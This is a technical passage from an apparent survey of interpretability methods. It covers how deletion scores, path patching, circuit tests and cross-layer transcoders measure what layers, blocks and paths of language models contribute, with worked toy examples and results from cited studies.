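| Baichuan2 7B | 56.1 | 54.8 | 38.8 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 54.7 | 52.7 | 37.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 60.5 | 60.1 | 40.8 |

The finer unit improved accuracy in all six models, but never by much more than two points. Measuring again after each removal improved it by between 3.5 and almost 20 points. The choice of unit matters, but much less than accounting for how a unit's score changes when other units are removed.

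Developers may still prefer to delete whole layers. *Compressing LLMs with MoP* (2026) points out that a layer is the smallest unit we can remove while keeping the rest of the architecture uniform. That is a good engineering reason, but it doesn't make the layer a better unit for explaining what a model computes.

### The least important pair

Even measuring the remaining layers again after each deletion can miss the best group to delete. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which layers 27 and 10 of a language model were the least important when measured individually. Deleting both gave a perplexity of 15.454. Deleting layer 27 and then measuring the rest again led to the same pair. But deleting layers 10 and 11 was slightly better, with a perplexity of 15.428, although layer 11 was only the third least important individually.

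Ding and colleagues ranked layers by estimated Shapley values, because an exact calculation for a 32-layer model would require running about four billion versions of it, each with a different set of layers removed. They measured the performance of a sample of these versions, trained a small network to predict the performance of others, and averaged how much each layer added across many predictions.

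The results were mixed. Removing 12 layers from Llama 2 7B gave a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 38.1 with the Shapley method and 58.1 with SLEB, which deletes one layer at a time and measures again. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 304.5 and 126.9, although the Shapley method did better on two other text collections. Mixed results are not surprising, because a Shapley value gives each layer one average, and two layers that can replace each other may have the same values as two layers that need each other.

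In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination instead of relying on estimates. To keep the number manageable, they paired neighbouring layers and deleted up to six pairs at a time (four for the largest model), which took about 53,000 pruned models. For each combination, they compared the rise in loss with the sum of the rises from deleting its pairs separately. The interaction share is the average gap between the two, as a percentage of the average rise in loss. The table also gives the extra perplexity when the deleted pairs must be next to each other, compared with the best choice of any four pairs.

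| Model | Interaction share, 2 groups deleted | Interaction share, most groups deleted | Extra perplexity, 4 neighbouring groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (6 groups) | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 31% (6 groups) | 252% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 25% (6 groups) | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (4 groups) | 18% |

The scores from deleting each group alone predict the damage from deleting two groups of Llama 3.1 8B fairly well, but they are poor predictors for six groups of Qwen3-1.7B. A few groups, usually including the earliest layers, more than double the perplexity when deleted alone. For these, the sum of the scores far overestimates the combined damage, because further deletions do little more harm to a model that has already failed. Among the other groups, the sum underestimates the damage from deleting two close neighbours. This gap shrinks with distance and is close to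 zero for groups more than about ten layers apart.

The extra damage matters in practice because the least important layers tend to be close together, so a method that deletes the lowest-scoring layers removes a nearly unbroken run. Removing four groups from Gemma 3 4B this way gave a perplexity 581 per cent higher than removing the best combination of four. When four or more groups were removed, the best combination always consisted of two or three separate runs.

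### The score depends on the replacement

Su and colleagues repeated the tests but repaired the network by replacing each run of deleted layers with one matrix, fitted to keep the stream after the gap as close as possible to the original. The best layers to delete now formed a single run of neighbours or two separate runs. One matrix can approximate the combined work of several neighbouring layers, including part of their joint effect, whereas matrices at separate gaps are each fitted as if the rest of the network were intact. Repairing the combination that was best without repair gave a perplexity 5 to 33 per cent above the best possible with repair.

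In *From Layers to Submodules*, Cunegatti, Vukojevic and colleagues (2026) reached a different answer using a different kind of replacement. They replaced each deleted attention block or MLP with its own simple linear approximation. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity was lower when the replaced blocks were scattered across the model than when they came from one run of layers, whether the blocks in that run were replaced separately or with a single approximation. Across five instruction-tuned models with a quarter of the attention blocks and MLPs replaced, the method kept an average of 84.6 per cent of the original accuracy, against 81.6 per cent for the best rival. The two studies are compatible, because a unit that is easy to replace with one tool may be hard to replace with another. Describing a layer as "unimportant" is therefore incomplete without specifying what replaces it.

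The score also depends on the task. Su and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, choosing layers whose removal kept perplexity low. Both models lost their middle layers and scored 24 to 28 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. When the researchers chose layers by ShortGPT's similarity rule instead, they deleted deeper layers and the models scored 67.1 and 68.4 per cent, despite much higher perplexity. The deep layers that older results described as "ineffective" may therefore contribute little to multiple-choice answers but still matter for predicting ordinary text.

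### Normalisation rescales everyone's contribution

Normalisation makes even direct effects hard to measure. It divides the residual stream by a length that depends on all the writes, so changing one block's write also rescales all the others.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the score of the right answer is the first number divided by the stream's length. One block writes (2, 5), and everything else in the stream adds up to (4, 3). The total is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the score is 0.6. The block appears to contribute 2/10 = 0.2 of this, which is its direct effect. But if we delete the block, the stream is (4, 3), with length 5, and the score rises to 0.8, so the block's deletion score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The two measures differ even though the deletion didn't change any later block's output.

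We can avoid the conflict by freezing the length at its value in the intact run, which is how Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation. Deleting the block then lowers the score to 0.4, as we would expect from its write. Direct effects also become additive, so a merged unit's score is the sum of its parts' scores. But the actual model doesn't freeze the length, so a frozen score divides the credit for one run and doesn't describe what the model would do without the block. An ordinary deletion score does measure that.

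The distortion grows with the size of the unit. Suppose 100 writes of length 1 are all perpendicular, so that the stream's length is √100 = 10. Deleting one write shortens the stream to about 9.95, and each remaining write counts for 0.5 per cent more. Deleting half shortens it to about 7.07, and each remaining write counts for 41 per cent more. Most blocks also normalise their input, so the change affects both later computations and the final scores. Deleting a group of layers therefore removes their work and strengthens the signal from everything else.

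### Later blocks can hide the damage

Later blocks may also change their own writes after a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), among other papers, report this self-repair in attention blocks. Normalisation can account for part of the apparent repair, because it gives the remaining writes more weight even if no later block changes its own.

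But a deletion score of zero doesn't show that self-repair has happened. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with two small models. In both, the first block writes a value, say 5, into an empty stream. In the erasure model, the second block writes the negative of whatever the first one wrote. In the self-repair model, the second block writes 5 only if the first block's 5 is missing.

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
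|---|---|---|
| First block's write | 5 | 5 |
| Output of the intact model | 0 | 5 |
| Deletion score of the first block | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score of the second block | −5 | 0 |
| Deletion score of both blocks as one unit | 0 | 5 |

The first block writes the same output and has the same deletion score in both models. In one model that output is useless, while in the other it is useful but the second block fully compensates when the first is deleted. Scoring the two blocks as a single unit distinguishes the two cases.

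Real models seem to do some of both. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the writes of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, it averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have the pattern, and in the OLMo models it appeared only later in training.

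Part of what a layer writes disappears one step later, so a score based on that layer's write includes content that won't last. The pattern also changes with the size of the unit. The writes of attention blocks tended to agree with those of other attention blocks, while MLPs tended to oppose both the preceding attention block and the preceding MLP. Someone who studied only attention blocks would therefore see mutual support and miss the correction that appears between whole layers.

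Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's write up or down in the next layer's input. The stronger the write, the more the next layer opposed it, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the write, the next layer often wrote in the same direction, partly replacing it. They caution that removing a write creates unusual inputs, and that the replacement may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

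If a single mechanism does both, it works like a thermostat, and it would make single deletions misleading. Suppose one layer writes 10 in some useful direction and the next writes −2, for a total of 8. Without the first layer, the second writes 3, so the first layer's deletion score is 8 − 3 = 5. Without the second, the total is 10, so its deletion score is −2. The two scores add up to 3, but deleting both layers lowers the total by 8. Su and colleagues found this kind of excess when they deleted neighbouring groups, and it persisted when they replaced each deleted layer's write with its average. Mutual correction could account for some of the excess, although Patrawala and colleagues measured opposition only between adjacent layers, and the excess extends over several.

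## How are the effects of single connections and paths measured?

To separate a block's own contribution from the responses of later blocks, researchers can change only what one block passes to one later block, or only the signal along a single path, instead of deleting the whole block. They leave everything else as it was.

### Cutting a block, an edge or a path

In order of increasing precision, the three interventions are

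- node ablation, which changes a block's write for everything that follows it
- edge ablation, which changes the write only in the input to one later block, or only in the final sum
- path ablation, which changes a single route from input to output.

The two-block network with y₀ = 1, f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2) outputs 4. Block 1 writes 2, which two edges carry, one to block 2 and one to the output.

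| What we cut | Input to block 2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Edge from block 1 to the output | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Edge from block 1 to block 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Block 1 itself | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cutting the edge from block 1 to the output measures the block's direct effect, 2, and cutting the whole block measures its total effect, 3. The difference of 1 is the indirect effect, which passes through block 2. The two edge scores add up to the node score because the edges meet only in the final addition. In a larger network, edge scores often don't add up to the node score, for the same reasons that the deletion scores of whole blocks don't add up.

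An edge can also belong to several paths. Suppose we add a third block that writes a copy of its input, which raises the output to 8. The part of block 2's write that comes from block 1 now reaches the output both directly and through block 3. Cutting the edge from block 1 to block 2 lowers the output by 2, while cutting only one of the two paths lowers it by 1. Cutting only one path requires block 2 to send its normal write along one path and an altered write along the other, which is impossible in an ordinary run.

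### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, solve this by copying the shared parts. The name "path patching" comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which used it for a simpler test of how one attention head affects others. In Miller and colleagues' terms, that earlier test is an edge ablation. The general method has five steps:

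1. Choose a set of inputs and a drawing of the network. The drawing determines which paths exist.
2. Wherever several later parts use the same result, copy the part that produces it, together with everything leading up to it. Continue until nothing is shared. This gives the unraveled tree, with one copy of the input for each path.
3. State which paths matter for the behaviour.
4. Give those paths the original input, and give all the others a counterfactual input, such as a different sentence.
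5. Compare the output with the normal one. If the other paths really don't matter, it should stay the same.

For the two-block network, the tree computes

output = a + f₁(b) + f₂(c + f₁(d)),

where a, b, c and d are the four copies of the input. Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual is 2. Changing only d, the start of the path through both blocks, raises the output from 4 to 6. Changing all four copies raises it to 10, the network's normal output for an input of 2. The claim that the path through both blocks doesn't matter therefore leaves 2 of the total change of 6 unexplained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues average both quantities over many pairs of inputs and report

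proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect),

which is 67 per cent here. The result is negative if changing the supposedly unimportant paths alters the output more than changing all of them.

The measured effect of a path depends on the counterfactual value chosen. With a counterfactual of 2, changing c alone raises the output by 1, changing d alone raises it by 2, and changing both raises it by 3, so the two paths seem to contribute separately. With a counterfactual of 0, changing c, d or both lowers the output by 1, because either change is enough to push block 2 below its threshold.

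In a language model, the choice of counterfactual also determines what the test measures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continues with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the number in the input to one attention head lowered this to 82.5 per cent, but substituting a different number left it at 88.0 per cent. They suggest that the head helps to detect that a number is present, whatever its value.

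Path patching computes what Judea Pearl's work on causal inference calls a path-specific effect, which is the effect of changing an input when the change can travel only along chosen paths. If the chosen paths are all the paths through one block, this is the natural indirect effect through that block.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one counterfactual for all the changed paths. Suppose three heads compute the same thing and a later block averages their outputs. Using a different counterfactual sentence for each head would produce an average that might never occur in a normal run. With a single counterfactual, two paths whose effects cancel also count as unimportant together, even though each matters when changed alone. The computer can also store and reuse repeated results. But the number of paths still doubles with every residual block, so researchers usually test large groups of paths,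 such as all those that reach one head through another.

### How much does the standard account of induction heads explain?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They used a model with two attention blocks of eight heads each and no MLPs. A head sets its attention pattern by comparing a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones, then copies values from the positions it attends to. In the simplest account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the tokens, and its keys come through a first-block head that attends to the preceding token.

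The test used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts. It compared the loss at every token, so a lower loss at some tokens couldn't cancel out a higher loss at others. A score of 0% means that a claim does no better than ignoring the model's two induction heads.

| Paths that count as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The simplest account | 28.2% |
| Also the same tokens' routes through other first-block heads | 48.6% |
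| Also routes from a few more of the preceding tokens | 55.2% |
| Also routes that let one head repeat earlier words in general | 73.5% |

The simplest account leaves out most of what these two heads do. Its three parts, for the queries, keys and values, explained 49 to 64 per cent when tested separately, but their errors accumulated when all three restrictions applied at once. The last addition came from looking at the tokens where the account failed, which showed that one of the heads also made earlier words, such as names, more likely to reappear regardless of what came before them.

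A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others. For example, if the result is the majority vote of five identical components, any three of them explain 100 per cent of it.

### Circuits and their edges

A circuit is a part of the network's graph that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour. The best-known example, from *Interpretability in the Wild*, consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The behaviour is indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something.

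To test a circuit, researchers usually keep it and ablate everything else. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the formula for doing this with edges. The input to a unit v is

Σ [ iᵤ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤ) z′ᵤ ],

where the sum runs over all earlier units u. The switch iᵤ is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The vector zᵤ is u's output in the current run, and z′ᵤ is its output for a corrupted sentence, such as one with a different name in it. If every switch is 1, the model runs normally. If every switch is 0, it behaves as if it had received the corrupted sentence.

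The number of edges depends on the units. GPT-2 small has 325 edges if the units are residual blocks. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) counts 11,611 by treating every head as a unit. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 because they split each edge entering a head into separate query, key and value edges.

Testing these edges one at a time takes 32,491 runs for each pair of sentences. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the difference between z′ᵤ and zᵤ by the gradient of the loss at v's input. Because this extrapolates from a derivative, it can fail for large changes. In the two-block network, it estimates the effect of cutting the edge from block 1 to block 2 as 2 × 1 = 2, when the actual effect is 1. Using block 2's average slope over the whole change, which is 1/2, gives the correct effect of 2 × 1/2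 = 1.

Hanna and colleagues' improved method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. It doesn't vary each edge separately, so it remains an approximation. On six tasks, its circuits reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour at least as well as those from the simpler method. Both methods found mostly the same components as direct interventions did, so a large overlap with a known circuit isn't good evidence that a new circuit works.

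Comparing a circuit with random sets of edges is not a demanding test. A small random set is unlikely to contain many unbroken routes from input to output, so almost any connected circuit should do better. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

A further test is to ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses both tests, and requires that ablating the circuit do about as much damage as ablating the whole model. This requirement detects circuits that omit a backup, because the backup would preserve the behaviour.

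Li and colleagues searched directly for edges that a behaviour depends on. They trained a switch for each of GPT-2 small's 11,611 edges, aiming to make toxic text less likely while preserving performance on ordinary text. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic continuations, cutting 12 edges lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.944 to 0.567. The loss on ordinary text rose from 4.264 to 4.280. Fine-tuning removed almost all the toxicity, but it raised the loss on ordinary text that followed toxic text from 4.617 to 7.402. The 12 cuts raised that loss only to 4.623.

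These 12 edges are a cut, not a circuit in the usual sense. If a behaviour can use either of two routes, a circuit has to include only one of them to preserve the behaviour, but a cut has to break both to stop it.

### The same circuit can score 87 per cent or more than 100

*Interpretability in the Wild* defines its circuit as a set of edges but tests it by ablating nodes. The test replaces the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages, along with the outputs of the circuit's heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. After these replacements, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names was 87 per cent of its normal size.

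When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the percentages were much higher. The median was well over 100 per cent at the specified token positions, even though this version of the test is closest to the original claim.

Node ablation keeps every connection between the circuit's heads, even those that aren't part of the circuit. Edge ablation removes those connections too. The higher score under edge ablation suggests that, on balance, the omitted connections reduce the model's preference for the correct name. A faithful circuit should reproduce the model's preference, but this one exaggerates it, so the higher score doesn't make the circuit better than the 87 per cent suggested.

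The score was also lower when Miller and colleagues used replacement values from another sentence instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position. It depends, too, on whether we average the gaps or the percentages. Suppose the model's normal gaps for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 2. Comparing the average gaps gives 80 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 50 and 200, gives 125. On the real task, scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model well on average but poorly on many examples.

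The replacement values can push the model towards a wrong answer. For a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing the entire model's activations with averages gave about 33 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Replacing them with values from a corrupted prompt gave 0 per cent, because that prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

### Even a compiled model has two correct circuits

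These disagreements may arise only because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2. To check, Miller and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their models computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Because the program is known, we know exactly what every edge does.

One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the tokens' positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Replacing the edge's values with those from another input keeps the positions the same, so the model still works and the circuit doesn't need the edge. Both circuits are correct for the kind of ablation used to find them.

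An earlier study compared the results of three automatic circuit-finding methods with the circuit that zero ablation requires, although the methods themselves used or approximated replacement from other inputs. None recovered that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that replacement from other inputs requires, and adapted the two methods that had worked on nodes to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Scoring edges matters because two important nodes can have an unimportant edge between them, which node scores can't reveal.

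They advise matching the test to the claim. Researchers who specify a circuit as edges should ablate edges, and those who specify token positions should ablate at those positions. Often no single replacement value is right, because the choice helps define the question being asked. For the sentences about Alice and Bob, zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include the decision to produce a name at all. Mean ablation is suitable if we take that decision for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

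In newer work, a circuit's score can still depend on which replacement values are used to test it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, then tests the resulting circuits with values from a corrupted prompt. With averages instead, its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scores 0.92.

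Its results also show that cutting edges one at a time can reveal little about their combined effect. For indirect object identification, cutting all the edges of a condensed circuit lowered median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting a random set of the same size. But a median of only 15 per cent of the circuit's edges mattered when cut alone, and in circuits from the original models the median was zero.

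### Measuring all paths of one length

Testing every path separately soon becomes impossible, but we can sometimes test all paths of the same length together. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to do this for models with attention blocks and no MLPs:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save what each head would write, but add nothing to the stream. Every head now receives only the embedding, and the prediction comes from the direct path alone.
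3. Run it once more with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add its output from the previous run to the stream. The prediction now also includes every path through one head.
4. Repeat step 3. Each further run includes paths through one more head.

The difference in loss between successive runs is the marginal effect of paths of a given length. Measuring these effects in a model with L attention blocks takes at most L + 2 runs, however many heads each block has.

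To see why it works, take two linear blocks, f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = 3y, with an input of 1. In the second step the output is 1, and we save writes of 2 and 3. Adding these in the next run gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In that run block 2 receives 1 + 2 = 3, so we save 9 as its new write. The run after that gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12, the same as the intact network. The two single-block paths together increase the output by 5, and the path through both blocks increases it by 6.

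The procedure also runs on nonlinear blocks, but each increase is no longer the output of a separate path. With the usual f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2), the successive outputs are 1, 3 and 4, and the final increase, from 3 to 4, is the blocks' joint effect. Saving the attention patterns avoids this problem.

Elhage and colleagues used this method to find that the virtual heads in their two-block model matter little, even combined. Most of the benefit from single heads came from those in the second block.

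Like the path expansion, the test leaves out one head's influence on where another attends. Induction heads depend on this influence, so the model may still need two heads in sequence. Path patching can test this influence because it lets the attention patterns change. Elhage and colleagues note that variants of their procedure could also isolate queries or keys.

### Four kinds of route through a deep network

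For networks with MLPs, researchers can group paths by the kinds of block they go through. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* does this for small changes in the stream. It calculates the effect of a change four times, once with all later blocks responding to it, once with the attention blocks held fixed, once with the MLPs held fixed, and once with both held fixed. The last calculation gives the part of the effect that bypasses every block, and subtraction gives the attention-only, MLP-only and mixed parts. In a stack of several layers, the mixed part includes paths that go through an MLP before an attention block as well as the reverse.

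These parts can oppose one another. In a single layer where attention has a slope of −0.5 and the MLP has a slope of 3, a change of 1 produces 1 through the bypass, −0.5 through attention, 3 through the MLP and −1.5 through both, for a net effect of 2. The paper measures this by dividing the square of the sum by the sum of the squares, which gives 4/12.5 = 0.32 here. A value below 1 means the parts largely cancel, and a value above 1 means they reinforce one another.

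The paper added a change to a hidden layer in four image classifiers to imitate the effect of altering the background of a bird photograph. It also added random changes of the same size. The table gives the average ratios for 1,024 images.

| Network | Background change | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.158 | 1.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.754 | 1.377 |
| Swin-T | 1.113 | 0.992 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.284 | 0.277 |

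The last two are both transformers, so strong cancellation is not a general property of transformers. In ViT-B/16, random changes cancel as much as the background change does, so the cancellation doesn't show that this network has learned to suppress backgrounds. The rows for residual networks are also hard to compare with the others, because their four routes go through or past the convolutions of two successive blocks. In ResNet-18, the longest route, through both sets of convolutions, accounted for 90.6 per cent of the squared gradient, whereas Veit and colleagues found mostly short gradient paths in a network of 54 blocks.

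The ratio also depends on how we group the paths. Grouping ViT-B/16's paths by whether they pass through three earlier or three later layers, instead of by attention and MLP, raised the ratio from 0.284 to 0.409, although the total effect was the same. In the language models Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, a change that encoded a relation between two entities at first seemed to cancel only slightly more than a random one. Splitting the last MLP into two groups of neurons revealed opposing neurons within a single route, and the difference in the ratio grew from −0.03 to −0.11 in Qwen and from −0.05 to −0.17 in Llama.

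Derivatives describe only small changes, so the paper also reports runs of ViT-B/16 with the relevant blocks held fixed and changes of two sizes added. The mixed part opposed the other three just as the derivatives predicted. This supports the split for changes of those sizes, though not for deleting whole blocks.

### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

If a circuit explains how a model does one task, it should involve the same parts across examples, and removing it should hurt that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG to select the most important 10% of units. A task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as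 units, and once with single MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large units were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but varied greatly from example to example. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, and when they used a second method for choosing units. But the two methods often chose different units. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 with large units (the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either), while EAP-IG's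 circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Some of the overlap between tasks follows from the choice of unit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a tenth of its units is 23. EAP-IG's circuits for the Gemma 2 models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Any two selections of 23 from the 26 MLP blocks share at least 20, however different the tasks are. Two tasks that share an MLP block can also use different neurons within it, since each block contains thousands.

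Li and Subramani compare only the units in each circuit, not the edges between them, so two tasks that connect the same heads and MLPs differently would count as having the same circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares both units and edges in Gemma 3 12B and finds that tasks share far more of their heads and MLPs than of their edges. This could mean that the model reuses general-purpose parts in different combinations. But the paper notes that larger models may spread a computation over many equivalent routes. Two tasks could then have different top-ranked edges even if they rely on much the same mechanism.

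## When do layers, blocks and paths all fail as units?

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks look much alike across tasks, while circuits of neurons vary from example to example. One possible reason is that what a model learns doesn't match the parts its designers built. For instance, the information that a text mentions Copenhagen may build up over several layers, persist through many more, and share neurons with unrelated information. Some newer models also lack the single running sum that the definitions of a write and a path depend on.

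### One feature, many layers

Researchers use "feature" for a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a mention of Copenhagen. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the stream at one layer from a few active features out of a large dictionary. If we train one for every layer, a feature that persists across layers is listed separately for each of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that are present at five successive layers and combine into a third, which is present from the middle layer on. The autoencoders would list these three features as 13.

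Their alternative, the crosscoder, takes in the stream at all layers at once. If hₗ is the stream after layer l, then

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗhₗ + b) and ĥₗ = Dₗz + bₗ.

All layers share one list of feature strengths, z, and each layer has its own matrix Dₗ that turns z back into an estimate ĥₗ of that layer's residual stream. Training reduces the total error over all layers and penalises active features. Copies in different layers count as the same feature if they are active on the same text, even if they point in different directions. In an 18-layer model, the directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, often while the feature stayed strong, so the skip connections don't simply carry these features along unchanged.

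A crosscoder feature that helps reconstruct many layers may still depend on input from very few. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four language models. They blanked out one layer's input at a time, recorded how much each feature's activation changed, and divided the sum of the changes by the largest one. For example, changes of 8, 4, 2 and 2 give a score of 16/8 = 2. The typical feature covered more than seven layers when judged by the size of its output weights, but only about two by this test. Their improved crosscoder, which randomly hides layers during training, roughly doubled the score. But hiding layers rewards features that span several layers, so the higher score doesn't prove that the model's own features are that broad.

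### Replacing the MLPs

A crosscoder describes what the stream contains, not how the model computed it, and its features can even depend on later layers. The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, imitates the computation of the MLPs instead. Each feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

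aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗhₗ) and ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, with k running from 1 to l.

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero, and ŷₗ is the estimate of the MLP's write at layer l.

| Tool | Takes in | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The stream at one layer | The same stream |
| Crosscoder | The stream at many layers | The stream at all those layers |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input to one MLP | That MLP's write |
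| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer, for each feature | The writes of that layer's MLP and all later ones, together with other features |

The drawback is that the number of decoding matrices grows with the square of the depth, as Barez and colleagues point out. By their formula, a 32-layer model needs 528.

Replacing the MLPs with their reconstructions gives a replacement model. Once Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns and normalisation for a given prompt, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. An edge between two features combines all the routes between them that pass only through attention heads and skip connections.

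Merging repeated features shortens the explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. In this comparison, the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. (These lengths count steps between features, so we can't compare them with the 5 to 17 blocks that Veit and colleagues found for gradients.)

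The reconstruction is far from complete. The normalised error was about 11.5 per cent for an 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million features. The 18-layer replacement model matched the original's top prediction on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. When studying a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the missing part of each write as an "error node". This makes the outputs match exactly, but the error nodes are unexplained. On a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes.

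### Does the replacement take the same steps?

Even a perfect reconstruction could compute the right values in a different way from the original network. In the earlier two-block network, f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = max(0, y − 2), so block 2 receives 3y₀ and writes max(0, 3y₀ − 2). A single feature that depends only on the input y₀ can compute block 2's write. The replacement then reproduces both blocks' writes for every input but has no link from block 1 to block 2. If we remove block 1 at y₀ = 1, block 2's write drops from 1 to 0 in the original network but stays at 1 in the replacement.

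Ameisen and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides. They reply that training on varied text and matching the MLP output at every layer should limit the divergence, and that experiments on the original model can check the rest. In their graphs, one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. When they perturbed the original model and the replacement in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They acknowledge that the replacement is not guaranteed to use the same mechanism as the original model.

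In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) defends transcoders by analogy with sorting algorithms. If two algorithms must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature can contribute to a later layer's output without using the steps in between, as in the two-block example. Olah also shows that even a single-layer transcoder can go wrong. When one input made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original network only computed absolute values and had memorised nothing. Training the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs largely solved the problem in this small example.

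*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested the objection on a hand-built network. The network takes four yes-or-no inputs and computes whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table for the final answer. A per-layer transcoder, which can't skip a layer, recovered both steps.

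The training penalty favours such shortcuts. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds a full new term to the penalty, while letting an active feature contribute to more layers adds little. The penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors, and the combined length of four equally long vectors is only twice the length of one.

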